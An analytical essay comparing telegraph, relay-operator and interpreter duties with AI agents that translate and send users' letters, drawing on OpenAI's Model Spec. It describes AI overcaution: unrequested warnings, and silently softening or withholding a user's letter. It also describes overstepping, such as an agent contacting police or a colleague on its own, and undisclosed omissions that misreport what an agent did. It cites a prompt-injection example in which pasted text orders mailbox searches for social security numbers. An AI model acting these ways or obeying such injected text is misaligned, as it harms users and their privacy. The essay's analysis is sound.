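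The plaintiff lost *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1940). Judge Magruder began with the company's duty to serve the public without discrimination, and reasoned that its protection from liability had to be broad enough for it to do this quickly. Western Union's Boston offices had handled 72,626 messages on the day of the disputed message. If the company were liable for libels, its clerks would have to study each message rather than just count the words, and pass doubtful ones to an office with lawyers. Some messages that people had a right to send would arrive late or not at all. Inspection might also hurt the person it was supposed to protect, because more employees would read the libel. An AI provider that sends suspicious messages to human reviewers creates the same risk.

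The company also could not expect clerks to know whether a sender was legally privileged to make a defamatory statement. Courts disagreed about whether citizens could publish damaging factual claims about a candidate if they honestly believed them, and California's Supreme Court had reversed its own position. Magruder concluded that a telegraph company could be liable, if at all, only in the rare case where the employee happened to know that the message was spurious or that the sender was acting in bad faith to damage someone's reputation.

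Magruder made two independent arguments. The first, that reading every message slows down a telegraph office, hardly applies to an AI agent, which has to read the letter anyway to translate it. The second still applies, because the agent, like the telegraph clerk, can't tell from the letter whether the landlord stole from the tenant's flat or whether she honestly believes he did.

New York's courts considered whether a complaint from the victim changes this, since it gives the company a reason to investigate. Donald Jackson, who had a weekly radio programme in Buffalo, told listeners to ring two telephone numbers, where they heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Anderson took the telephone company a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as the father of such a child. A manager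 listened to the recording and offered to try to make Jackson stop, but Jackson carried on and added new accusations.

An intermediate court thought the company's failure to act could amount to reckless disregard for the truth. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), the state's highest court reversed that decision and adopted Justice Witmer's dissent. Witmer pointed out that Jackson could sue the company if it cut him off, and Anderson could sue if it did not. He also imagined a political party that criticised an official in a telephone campaign. If the official's complaint forced the company to investigate, the company would have to decide who was telling the truth, and a mistake could silence the party when it most needed to reach voters. Anderson already had a remedy, which was to sue Jackson.

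In *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974), Judge Gabrielli agreed with the result for a simpler reason, which was that the telephone company had not published anything. It had rented out equipment, and nobody would hold IBM responsible for a libel typed on a rented typewriter, even if IBM knew about it. A telegraph company did publish the libel, because its employees handled and transmitted the message, so it needed a special privilege to escape liability. On this reasoning, an agent that forwards a recording is like the telephone company, while one that translates a letter into Portuguese is at least as involved as the telegraph clerk.

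Gabrielli also mentioned an earlier New York decision relevant to disclaimers, in which a court refused to let the telephone company require customers who rented its recording equipment to state their names and addresses in their messages. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Carlin*, where the company could exclude a whole subject. The New York court treated the telephone company's rules as government action because a state regulator had to approve them, whereas the Ninth Circuit treated Mountain Bell's policy as private. Whether the Constitution limited a company's rules therefore depended on how closely the state was involved in them, which is little help in judging whether the rules were good.

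### Was protection the price of neutrality?

*Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) argues for seeing these rules as an exchange. A carrier gives up the right to choose among senders and messages, and in return the law protects it from liability for what the messages contain. The government may add other rewards, such as a monopoly or the power to take land, and the public gets a network that everyone can use. The paper's best example is a 1913 settlement in which AT&T promised to connect small telephone companies to its long-distance lines and the government dropped an antitrust case against it.

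Candeub uses this history to criticise section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In his view, the large platforms received a carrier's protection without accepting a carrier's duties. He had worked on lawsuits that accused Twitter of discrimination, so he had a stake in the matter. Volokh discusses a milder approach, in which Congress would offer the protection only for functions that a platform agreed to run as a common carrier.

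As a historical account, the bargain explains *O'Brien* better than *Anderson*. In *O'Brien*, Magruder derived the telegraph company's protection from its duty to carry. But Gabrielli's argument in *Anderson* would protect a company that rents out typewriters just as well, and no law required IBM to rent typewriters to everyone. Carriers of goods had to serve the public and were also strictly liable for losses, so a duty to serve did not always bring lighter liability. Candeub answers that the terms of the bargain varied by industry and period, and sometimes included heavier liability. That may be true, but a theory that fits both heavier and lighter liability does not predict very much.

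The bargain is more convincing as a principle of fairness. It would be unjust to force a company to carry a message and then make it pay for the harm the message does. But a company that chooses what to carry is not necessarily to blame for everything it lets through, particularly if it had no way of knowing that a message was false.

### Conduits and section 230

Modern internet law protects some companies for staying out of their customers' messages, whether or not they have to serve everyone. Section 512(a) of the U.S. copyright statute, passed in 1998, covers companies that transmit material across a network. Such a company does not owe damages for a customer's copyright infringement if it meets five conditions:

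- someone else started the transmission;
- an automatic process carried it out, and the company did not select the material;
- the company did not choose the recipients, except by responding automatically to someone's request;
- it kept no copy that other people could ordinarily get at, and kept none for longer than the transmission needed;
- it did not modify the content.

The company must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, so even a conduit may have to exclude some customers.

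Article 4 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) has a shorter test and covers illegal content of every kind, including defamation. A "mere conduit" is not liable for what it transmits if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. It may store the information briefly in transit. The Act's preamble allows technical changes that preserve the information's integrity, so a company can split a file into packets without losing its protection. Courts and authorities can still order a conduit to stop an infringement. An AI agent probably could not pass either test, if only because it so often changes the wording.

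Both tests would have suited the telegraph fairly well, because the customer wrote the message and named the recipient, and the operator was supposed to leave the words alone. But neither law requires a company to accept all customers. An internet company can turn someone away and remain a conduit for the people it serves, whereas a telegraph company had to accept all customers and transmit their messages unchanged.

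Section 230 goes further, since it protects companies that do choose what to carry. Its main provision bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A newspaper can be liable for printing a libellous letter, but Candeub notes that it is protected if a reader posts the same letter in its online forum. A second provision protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is lawful. A website can therefore delete some posts without becoming responsible for the ones it keeps.

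Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. It also covers only information that someone else provided, and a service counts as a provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A forum that displays the tenant's letter is clearly protected from liability for her accusation, but a service would not be protected for an accusation it added itself.

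The exceptions to the duty to carry, and the one way to lose the telegraph privilege, differ mainly in who makes the decision and how much that person has to know:

| Exception | What triggers it | Who decides | Knowledge required | Notice to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | The customer does not pay for the service | The company, within legal limits | The company's own accounts | Usually a warning before disconnection |
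| Abuse of other users | Harassing calls or disruption of the line | The company, subject to review by a court | Evidence of what the customer did | Usually a warning, but not always a hearing |
| Illegal gambling | Use of a line for an illegal gambling business | A law enforcement agency | Written official notice; the company's suspicion is not enough | Reasonable notice, and a chance to have service restored |
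| Obscene recorded messages | A commercial message that is legally obscene | Congress sets the ban and courts apply it | Proof in a criminal case | A criminal charge and a trial |
| Other sexual recordings on a dial-a-message network | The company's own content policy | The company | What the recording contains | No fixed rule |
| Robocalls | A calling pattern that suggests illegal or unwanted calls | The company's filter | Reasonable analysis, without proof about each call | A signal that the call was blocked, and free redress |
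| Unwanted advertising by post | The recipient objects to an advertisement as sexually provocative | The recipient | The recipient's opinion is enough | An official order, and a hearing before enforcement |
| Defamatory telegrams (liability for carrying them) | An employee transmits a libel despite knowing of the sender's bad faith | A court, afterwards | Actual knowledge, under *O'Brien* | None, because the company sends the message |

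## How do human interpreters and relay operators handle messages they object to?

An interpreter has to understand an insult before translating it, and a relay operator who voices a deaf caller's typed words has to say the insult aloud. A telegraph clerk, by contrast, could count the words in a telegram without taking in their meaning. An AI agent that translates a letter also has to work with its meaning, so the rules for interpreters and relay operators are its closest human precedent.

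American relay services let deaf people telephone people who can hear. Originally, the caller typed on a device connected to the telephone line, and an operator read the words aloud to the other person and typed back the reply. Strauss writes in *Implementing the Telecommunications Provisions* that without an operator, calling a plumber could mean travelling across town or asking a neighbour for a favour. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 required telephone companies to offer relay nationwide by July 1993. The FCC later approved IP Relay, for callers who type over the internet, and a video service for callers who sign to an interpreter.

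Congress gave relay operators the duties of a common carrier. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the FCC to prohibit them from "failing to fulfill the obligations of common carriers by refusing calls". The reason, according to Strauss, is that a deaf caller should be able to say anything to a plumber by telephone without a third person's approval, as a hearing caller can.

This argument from equality applies more to some users of AI agents than to others. A tenant who knows no Portuguese depends on her agent's translation roughly as a deaf caller depends on an operator, but a tenant who only wants her agent to forward a finished letter can send it herself if the agent refuses.

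### The operator's rules

Before the Act took effect, states had different rules for calls that operators found objectionable. Minnesota's contract required operators to relay every call, even an obscene or illegal one. Arizona and Virginia let them end calls about certain illegal activities and tell the police. Texas law required anyone who knew of child abuse to report it, so the company that ran the state's relay service made its operators report conversations about it. Strauss thought the Act ruled out content restrictions and urged the FCC to make that clear.

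The FCC mostly agreed. Its rules are in section 64.604 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Operators may not refuse a call or a series of calls, or limit how long a call lasts, under the FCC's *Mandatory minimum standards* (2019). They also may not intentionally alter a conversation. The FCC's *Mandatory minimum standards* (2015) requires them to relay everything verbatim, with four exceptions:

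- relaying the words would conflict with federal, state or local law on using telephone company facilities for illegal purposes;
- the user specifically asks for a summary;
- the user asks the operator to interpret between English and American Sign Language, which have different grammars;
- the user has a speech disability and the operator is repeating their words more clearly, in which case the operator may help the call along if the user stays in control and does not object.

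Only the first exception concerns what the caller is saying. It limits the duty to relay verbatim but not the ban on refusing calls. It also provides no way for an operator to establish that a call is illegal. Congress avoided that problem with gambling lines by making the telephone company wait for written notice from the police.

The secrecy rule is even stricter. The FCC bars operators from disclosing a conversation "regardless of content" or keeping a record of it after the call, "even if to do so would be inconsistent with state or local law". That overrides laws like the one in Texas. The main exception covers disclosures that section 705 of the Communications Act permits, such as answering a court's subpoena. Relay law therefore imposes a duty of secrecy that the basic definition of a common carrier lacks.

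Suppose our tenant is deaf and telephones her landlord through an operator. If she calls him a greedy liar, or something worse, the operator has to repeat it. If she threatens to break his legs, the first exception might allow the operator not to voice the threat, but the secrecy rule has no general exception for threats. This matters less if the operator voices the threat, because the landlord can then call the police himself.

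Operators sometimes have to end a call for reasons unrelated to the message. Under rules that AudiologyOnline summarised, a video interpreter must hang up, after a warning, if either person hides behind a privacy screen or stops responding for more than five minutes. Emergency calls and calls where someone is on hold are exempt.

### Stolen cards and silent operators

IP Relay removed a largely accidental safeguard against fraud. Callers to the older service used a telephone line, so the relay centre received their number. Internet callers sent only text, so the operator did not know who or where they were. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2006) describes the usual fraud, in which a caller, usually abroad, used an operator to phone an American shop, ordered goods that were easy to resell, paid with a stolen card number, and had the goods shipped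 out of the country.

An attentive operator could have spotted many of these fraudulent calls. The callers tended to offer several card numbers, knew little about the product, did not haggle, and changed the delivery arrangements after the shop had approved the order. But the FCC said an operator "may not interfere with the conversation", and the rules gave operators no role in law enforcement, so they had to read out card numbers even when they had good reason to think the cards were stolen.

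The shops also risked violating the Americans with Disabilities Act if they protected themselves by refusing relay calls while taking telephone orders from hearing customers. In 2007 the FCC reminded merchants that they generally could not hang up on relay calls, according to Gallaudet University (2007). But a rule meant to give deaf people equal access to the telephone was making businesses less willing to take their calls. Some rejected relay calls anyway, so honest deaf customers could not place their orders.

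In 2006 the FCC asked whether operators should be able to block or end suspicious calls, or warn the merchant. It recognised that this would take operators out of their role as "invisible conduits". It asked again in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks To Refresh the Record* (2012), this time arguing that calls that are "not legitimate relay calls" do not deserve the usual protections. This argument depends on who is calling, because a hearing thief is not entitled to use a relay service and refusing him does not deprive the deaf people it exists for.

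### Checking the caller instead of the call

The FCC's remedy was to find out who the callers were. In June 2008 the agency required IP Relay users to register and receive an ordinary ten-digit telephone number. That December it told relay companies to verify each user's name and address, for example by mailing a card to the address or checking identification on camera. Users also had to certify that they had a hearing or speech disability.

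Consumer groups worried that honest users would lose service during the change to this system, so the FCC made companies handle calls from new registrants immediately, before verifying them. This let fraudsters register, make calls until the check was finished, and presumably start again under another name. In June 2012 the FCC banned all calls by unverified new users except emergency calls. Consumer groups accepted the ban but wanted companies to finish each check within 72 hours, and the FCC declined to set a deadline. In a 2014 order, *Misuse Of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service*, the FCC also waived companies' duty to handle emergency calls from people they had registered but not verified.

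The FCC restricted access to the service but did not change the operators' duties. Its 2012 order gave them no new power to judge what callers said, and the 2019 edition of the rules still banned them from refusing calls. An operator who wrongly judges a caller dishonest cuts off a deaf customer in the middle of an order. A company that makes a mistake checking an address can correct it before the next call, though that may not help a new user who needs to make an urgent call.

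It still matters who does the checking, because a relay company paid by the minute can earn money from fraudulent calls. In March 2012 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against AT&T brought by Constance Lyttle, a former operator at one of its relay centres. The department's complaint alleged that fraudulent foreign callers made up as much as 95% of AT&T's IP Relay traffic (*United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case*). A public fund reimbursed relay companies at about $1.30 a minute, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012) put the payments to AT&T at more than $16 million. In an email from the case quoted by Econlib (2012), a manager was not worried by a fall in calls because it was "Easter Monday yesterday, which is celebrated in Nigeria".

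AT&T responded to the government's lawsuit by saying it had followed the relay rules. A spokesman told the Associated Press (2012) that the company had to "complete all calls by customers who identify themselves as disabled". Econlib agreed and mocked the government for suing a company that had complied with a regulation.

The defence is partly persuasive, since the FCC had insisted that new registrants be able to call at once. But the government's complaint was about registration and billing. According to Courthouse News, the government alleged that AT&T deliberately chose a registration system that did not check whether users were in the United States, because it expected honest checks to reduce its traffic. A duty to relay whatever callers say does not require a company to avoid learning who they are. AT&T later settled the case for $3.5 million, according to the Corporate Crime Reporter's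 *AT&T to Pay $3.5 Million to Settle False Claims Act Case*, so the 95% figure remains an allegation.

Verifying users would work less well for AI agents than for relay services. A relay service has a defined group of eligible users, and most of the fraudsters were outside it. Almost anyone may use an AI agent, so a fraudster can sign up as a valid customer. Verification would still remove his anonymity and make a ban harder to evade, but the provider would not know in advance that he was a fraudster.

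### Software replaces some of the operators

Strauss expected that speech technology would one day replace relay operators, and it has begun to. Starting in 2020, the FCC certified several captioned telephone services that rely entirely on automatic speech recognition. In late 2024 it certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to run IP Relay without human operators. Their software turns the hearing person's speech into text and reads the deaf user's typing aloud. T-Mobile still offered a service with human operators when the FCC reviewed the field in January 2026.

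That review, the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), contains proposals and questions, not a final decision. The agency thinks automatic captions are faster and cheaper than human ones and often at least as accurate. Disability organisations question how well fully automated relay performs on real calls and want objective standards for it. The FCC therefore asked how to measure accuracy, clarity and delay. It also asked whether IP Relay needs a stricter standard than captioned calls, because most IP Relay users cannot hear any of the speech and depend on the text alone, and whether every IP Relay service should have to offer a human operator. Comments were due by 18 May 2026, according to the Southeast ADA Center's *FCC Seeks Comments on Internet-Based TRS Modernization* (2026).

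The proposed amendments do not change the rules on verbatim relay and refusing calls. Those rules use the term "communications assistants", which made sense when every relay involved a person. The FCC should state explicitly that the rules also apply to software. InnoCaption told the agency that its system voices text "verbatim", but a company could one day add a language model that softened insults or left out certain words, and a deaf caller might never find out.

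The FCC also asked whether video relay companies should caption the interpreter's spoken English, so that deaf users, who cannot hear what the interpreter says on their behalf, can compare it with what they signed. Many users of AI translation are in the same position. The tenant cannot read the Portuguese letter her agent wrote to her landlord, and a translation back into English would give her at least a rough check on it.

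### Interpreters in courts and hospitals

Court interpreters work under a very strict version of the same rule. William Hewitt's *Court Interpretation* (1995), which the National Center for State Courts published as a guide for American states, contains a model code of conduct. Under the code, interpreters must not omit, add or explain anything. They must interpret obscene, rambling or incoherent answers and keep a witness's mistakes. They need not interpret word for word where that would distort the meaning, but they should preserve the speaker's style, so that the jury hears a crude answer as crude.

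Court interpreters need to preserve how a witness speaks because the jury has to judge the witness. In an experiment described in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors recordings of a Spanish-speaking witness and an interpreter. The interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address in one version and dropped them in the other. Jurors who heard the polite version thought better of the witness, including the witness's intelligence and trustworthiness. An interpreter who makes a rude witness sound courteous therefore changes the evidence, as does one who leaves out a witness's politeness, even if the facts are translated correctly.

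Court interpreters can step in only in the ways the code allows. They may ask the judge for permission to explain a term that has no equivalent. They should correct their own errors, and they must tell the court if they doubt their competence or have a bias that affects the case. If they learn that someone is in imminent danger, under the model code they report it to a judicial officer who is not involved in the proceedings. An interpreter who hears a threat therefore renders it for the record without toning it down, and takes any concern to someone with the authority to act on it.

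Medical interpreters have a little more freedom. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice* (2005) also requires them to repeat everything, including remarks that seem irrelevant or rude. They should tell the doctor and the patient beforehand that they will do this. The warning is sensible because it comes before anyone has spoken and implies no criticism of either person. Interpreters may also speak up to prevent serious harm, for example if the medical staff have overlooked a patient's life-threatening allergy. They must make clear when they are speaking for themselves, so that nobody mistakes their words for the patient's.

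Sign language interpreters also have a profession-wide code, which the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf and the National Association of the Deaf adopted in 2005. It requires confidentiality but allows exceptions, such as for laws on reporting abuse. The FCC's relay rule overrides state reporting laws, so the same interpreter may have to report abuse she learns about in a clinic but keep quiet about it on a relay call. This difference is defensible if relay is seen as part of the telephone network, but it is harder to defend from the point of view of an abused child.

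### Is the conduit a fiction?

Many researchers reject the idea that an interpreter is a conduit who passes on other people's words unchanged. For *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), Cecilia Wadensjö studied recordings of Swedish and Russian speakers talking through interpreters. She found that the interpreters also managed the conversation by deciding when to cut in, asking for clarification and settling whose turn it was. Someone has to do this, and usually only the interpreter understands both sides.

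In *The Interpreter as Institutional Gatekeeper* (2000), Brad Davidson described interpreters at a busy Californian hospital clinic who answered some of the patients' questions themselves and decided which complaints the doctor needed to hear. They did this to keep the clinic running on time, not out of hostility to the patients. The patients could not follow the English, so they were badly placed to object.

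These findings are often cited together against the conduit model, but they support different conclusions. Wadensjö's work shows that an interpreter cannot avoid taking part in a conversation. Davidson's shows what can go wrong when interpreters take part too freely, which supports a stricter rule, or at least better enforcement of the old one. *Errors in Medical Interpretation* (Glenn Flores and colleagues, 2003) adds to that argument. It examined 13 paediatric visits and found an average of 31 interpreting errors per visit. More than half of the errors were omissions, and 63% of all errors could have affected the child's care. That share was 77% for untrained stand-ins and 53% for hospital interpreters. The sample is small, but the results give little support for allowing interpreters more freedom to leave things out.

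The profession has answered the critics by widening the interpreter's role while keeping the duty to be complete. The California Healthcare Interpreters Association's 2002 standards describe four roles: converting messages, clarifying them, explaining cultural misunderstandings and, in some cases, acting as the patient's advocate. The last role is optional and the most disputed. Courts have kept to a narrower role, which makes sense because a courtroom already has lawyers to argue for each side and a judge to deal with misconduct, while a frightened patient may have only the interpreter.

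Robyn Dean and Robert Pollard, who trained sign language interpreters, took the criticism further. They argued that interpreters should think like doctors or teachers, weighing the likely consequences of acting or holding back instead of always staying neutral. This fairly describes how skilled interpreters work. But it requires a lot of judgement, and an interpreter in the room can see the patient's face, while an AI agent may have only one letter and not know what the landlord did last month.

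When interpreters lack context, they can simply ask for it. In June 2006 the FCC confirmed that video relay interpreters may question a caller before the call begins if they need to know what the call is about, because one sign can mean different things in different contexts. The agency called such questions "universal practice in the interpreting profession", according to Gallaudet University's *Miscellaneous FCC Items* (2006). If the interpreter and the caller still cannot understand each other, another interpreter may take over.

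## What do AI companies tell their models to do with a user's message?

Relay operators and interpreters get their rules from regulators, courts and professional bodies, but an AI agent gets most of its rules from the company that trained the model. OpenAI's rules are useful here because they deal directly with text that a user has supplied, and because OpenAI (2025) gives its reasons and works through examples in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*.

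Some of these rules are "root-level", so neither the user nor the business deploying the model can switch them off. Most of the others are defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it limits intellectual freedom only where it thinks it must. This is close to how a carrier thinks. But OpenAI also wants to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm", and a similar worry about controversy led Verizon to refuse NARAL's texts.

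### The transformation exception

OpenAI divides the material its models should not freely produce into three categories. The only prohibited material is sexual content involving minors. Restricted material includes detailed instructions for making weapons, private information about people, and political messages designed to manipulate a particular person or group. Sensitive material includes erotica, gore, extremist propaganda and hateful content such as ethnic slurs. A model may produce sensitive material in a suitable context, such as a history lesson.

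A good reason is not enough to unlock restricted material. A historian who asks for a recipe for a nerve agent should get the same refusal as anyone else. But a model may transform restricted or sensitive text that the user already has, under these conditions:

- The task is a transformation, such as translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting or correcting grammar.
- The user has supplied the text itself. A title or a link does not count, and the model may not use one to fetch the text.
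- Everything restricted or sensitive in the output comes from the user's text. The model may not add harmful material, guess at missing parts, or correct instructions for doing harm.
- The text contains no sexual content involving minors.
- No other rule forbids the result, because the exception lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive material.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the model simply translates the question. In another, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model makes the spreadsheet, although it should refuse to look up the same people's private numbers.

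OpenAI's ban on repairing dangerous text makes a model less helpful than an ordinary translator. A model translating a poison recipe with one obviously wrong quantity has to leave the error in. Court interpreters also keep a speaker's mistakes, but they do it to preserve evidence, while OpenAI wants to avoid making a dangerous text work.

OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that a user who already has a text gains little dangerous ability from a new version of it. Ordinary software can also translate, format and check spelling. Many people, including moderators who classify unpleasant material for websites, have good reasons to process it.

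This reasoning works well for a poison recipe, where the danger lies in what the user learns, but less well for messages, which harm the recipient. The tenant already knew the slur, but her Portuguese-speaking landlord could not read it until the agent translated it. The point about ordinary software still holds, since she could paste her letter into any translation program. A better reason to translate the letter faithfully is that the words are hers and the landlord will judge her by them, which is also why a court interpreter repeats an insult.

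OpenAI does not expect the model to catch every misuse. The company may also block requests, monitor for unusual activity or respond to complaints in the surrounding system, partly because a model often lacks the context to judge a request. The FCC similarly dealt with relay fraud by checking callers instead of calls.

### Translating a message and sending it

The exception applies to information, not actions. A user cannot make a forbidden action permissible by describing it as a "translation" of text she supplied. So when the tenant asks her agent to translate the letter with the slur into Portuguese and email it, the exception covers translating the letter but not sending it.

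That does not mean the agent must refuse to send the letter. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect, and says a model should keep side effects within the scope the user has agreed to. The tenant asked for this email to go to this person, so sending it is within scope. But her authorship does not justify sending it if another rule forbids that.

Telegraph companies didn't need this distinction because accepting a message and transmitting it were parts of one service. The distinction is reasonable for an AI agent because a sent email is usually harder to correct than a bad translation on a screen. But it does little to protect the recipient, since if the agent translated the letter and then declined to send it, the tenant could copy it into her own email within a minute.

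OpenAI tells models to refuse help when a user has shown an intention to do something illegal, and the transformation exception does not override that rule. The agent should therefore probably decline to help the tenant translate her threat to break the landlord's legs, although it could translate the same words for a police officer who had received them as evidence. The cannabis example suggests that OpenAI does not want models to look too hard for illegal intentions, since a traveller who asks where to buy cannabis may well be planning to break the law.

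OpenAI says its models should never question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This spares honest people from having to explain themselves, and little is lost because a dishonest person would lie anyway. But video relay interpreters ask questions when they don't know what a call is about, and the rule keeps models from using that method. An agent may still ask what a phrase means so that it can translate it properly.

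The model should also ask when the user seems to have made a mistake. Suppose the tenant writes, "I will be paying rent until you fix the ceiling," and has plainly left out "not". A telegraph clerk would have sent the sentence as written. OpenAI uses a missing "not" as an example of an error that a model should check before it takes a consequential step. Asking serves the tenant better than a carrier would and leaves the decision to her. OpenAI recognises that too many such questions would defeat their purpose, because users would start approving everything out of habit.

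Some of the text a user supplies may come from someone else. In another example, a user asks for an email to colleagues summarising an article on productivity. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model drafts the summary without that instruction, points it out and asks whether the user meant it. A strict duty to pass on everything would serve her badly here, but she needs to know that the model left something out.

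### Two advertisements for a roommate

The exception does not apply when the user only gives an instruction and the model writes the message. OpenAI illustrates the difference with two requests for a classified ad seeking a "fun and active" roommate in Brooklyn.

One user adds "No white people" to a request for an advertisement. The model says it can't include a racial exclusion because that would be discriminatory, and offers a cheerful advertisement without it. The other user adds "No parents," and the model writes the advertisement as asked, with the exclusion in the headline. Refusing the second request would be an error.

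The two requests fall under different rules. OpenAI's ban on hateful content aimed at protected groups, including racial groups, is root-level, so users can't override it. OpenAI places the parents' example under a weaker rule against gratuitous abuse, which a user can override by asking explicitly. A model writing on a user's behalf is therefore supposed to carry out exclusions that many people would find unkind, and to refuse only those that break a root-level rule.

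If the first user instead writes the whole advertisement himself, including the racial exclusion, and asks for a Spanish version, the model should apparently translate it. The exception covers hateful content along with other sensitive material. Whether the same three words are acceptable would then depend on who wrote them first.

This rule makes more sense as a way to keep the model from being the author than as a way to protect people looking for a room, who would read the same advertisement either way. The user can get around it by typing three words himself, but then he is their author. The D.C. Circuit's test for message carriers also depends on whose message it is.

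OpenAI tells its models to refuse a request for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If the user has already written such a letter, a model may correct its grammar. But it may not make the letter more upsetting, because it would have to invent new manipulation, which the exception for text the user supplies does not allow. Requests to "improve" a letter are the hardest to judge because many fall between these two cases.

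The model's answer about the racial exclusion tells the user what it left out, so it is a partial refusal rather than a silent alteration. OpenAI requires similar disclosure when local law calls for omissions beyond those in its own rules. In each such response, the model must tell the user what type of material it removed and why, and identify anything it added. The same duty would suit every letter an agent relays, especially a translation that the tenant cannot read.

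OpenAI is less consistent about warnings. It wants a model that is asked for a tobacco company's business plan to write it without first discussing whether selling tobacco is ethical. But when a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and shows no sign of wanting to build one, OpenAI's approved answer ends with an unrequested reminder that explosives are dangerous. The reminder does little harm because only the user sees it, but adding one would matter more if the agent were writing to a landlord on the user's behalf.

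### Who reports a threat?

Another of OpenAI's root-level rules bars models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model may consider the law when a higher rule requires it, but it may not adopt law enforcement as its own goal.

This applies even when the model wants to protect the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a stranger is loitering outside a frightened user's home at night. The model should explain how to call the emergency services, but OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to contact the police itself. A model also may not message a colleague on its own initiative to settle a quarrel the user has described. So the tenant's agent should not warn her landlord that she is angry, or tell his employer that her accusation looks doubtful.

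OpenAI keeps more freedom to act than it gives its models. It automatically monitors for violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The tenant's threat could therefore reach the police even though her agent did not report it.

Like a court interpreter, the model leaves dangers to someone with the authority to act on them. Dividing the work this way helps because a reviewer can look at more than one letter and can be held responsible for a mistake. But the service is much less private than a relay call, and a user who knows only that the model will not report her does not fully know how confidential it is.

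The same division applies to the 500 letters to strangers. OpenAI says spam and scams are hard to deal with through a model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the text afterwards. OpenAI relies mainly on the surrounding system to stop them, much as phone companies rely on filters for robocalls.

### What changed in October 2026

The 29 October 2026 edition kept essentially the same ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz compared the two texts and also found the company's "red-line" principles unchanged. Those principles already ruled out using models for child abuse, so the absolute exclusion in the transformation exception presumably remains.

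The rest of the exception and the rule against enforcers have probably also survived in some form, because neither was a default or a matter of style. According to Newsroom America, the revision adjusted some defaults and dropped much of the style guidance. It also explained existing principles more clearly and added guidance on context, oversight and agency.

One change does affect sending. The duty to control side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. A tenant, for example, can tell her agent not to check with her before every email. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. He also notes a new instruction that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so an agent that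 may not send a message should not pass it to another agent to send.

### Faithful to the words or to the intention?

OpenAI now calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this means a model should understand what people want and not just follow their instructions word for word. Faithfulness was simpler for a telegraph company, which only had to deliver the words it received.

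The two kinds of faithfulness usually require the same action when the user has finished writing. If the tenant says, "Send this as it is," she clearly intends the agent to send her exact words. If she says only, "Tell him I'm leaving," the agent has to consider what she intends in order to write a sensible message. A standard based on the user's intentions therefore suits composing much better than a carrier's standard does.

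It could also be used to excuse a lot of interference. An agent might reason that the tenant really wants a repaired ceiling and a peaceful life, and that calling someone a "greedy liar" will get her neither. The agent could then send a politer letter and consider that faithful to her deeper wishes.

OpenAI addresses this risk with an example similar to the tenant's first message. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it acknowledges that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this possibility and help her think about it, but it may not treat its prediction about what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz summarises the position as saying that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

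The tenant's agent may ask whether she would like to wait until morning to send the letter. If she says no, it should send the letter with the insults intact. It should not hold the letter overnight without telling her, or change "greedy liar" to "unresponsive landlord" because it expects her to be grateful later. This adds one question to the carrier norm, which is probably an improvement because people sometimes regret angry emails.

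However, the model is told to raise such concerns "when appropriate", which leaves much to its judgment. If the tenant is at her desk, answering a question takes a few seconds. If she has told the agent to send the letter at noon and then boarded a plane, the same question could delay the letter until after her Friday deadline. Once she has answered, asking again no longer helps her reflect.

The new edition also has defaults on social norms, and guidance that models should consider the circumstances of people their work affects. Politeness is a social norm, and the landlord is one of the people affected. But Constantin reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. The tenant's instruction to send the letter as written should therefore override a general preference for courtesy.

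### What the agent knows about the sender

A telegraph clerk usually knew only a customer's message and the address, but an agent may remember months of conversations, some of which could end up in a letter. The 2026 edition covers this under the heading "Consider context carefully".

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), information that is fine in a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. Likewise, if the tenant once mentioned that she had lost her job, her agent should not add this to a complaint about the ceiling, where it might make the landlord worry about the rent.

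A carrier that passes on only what the customer hands over follows this rule automatically, but an agent that writes the message itself has to take care to follow it. Disclosing a true fact that the user didn't mean to share can harm her as much as leaving out something she wanted to say.

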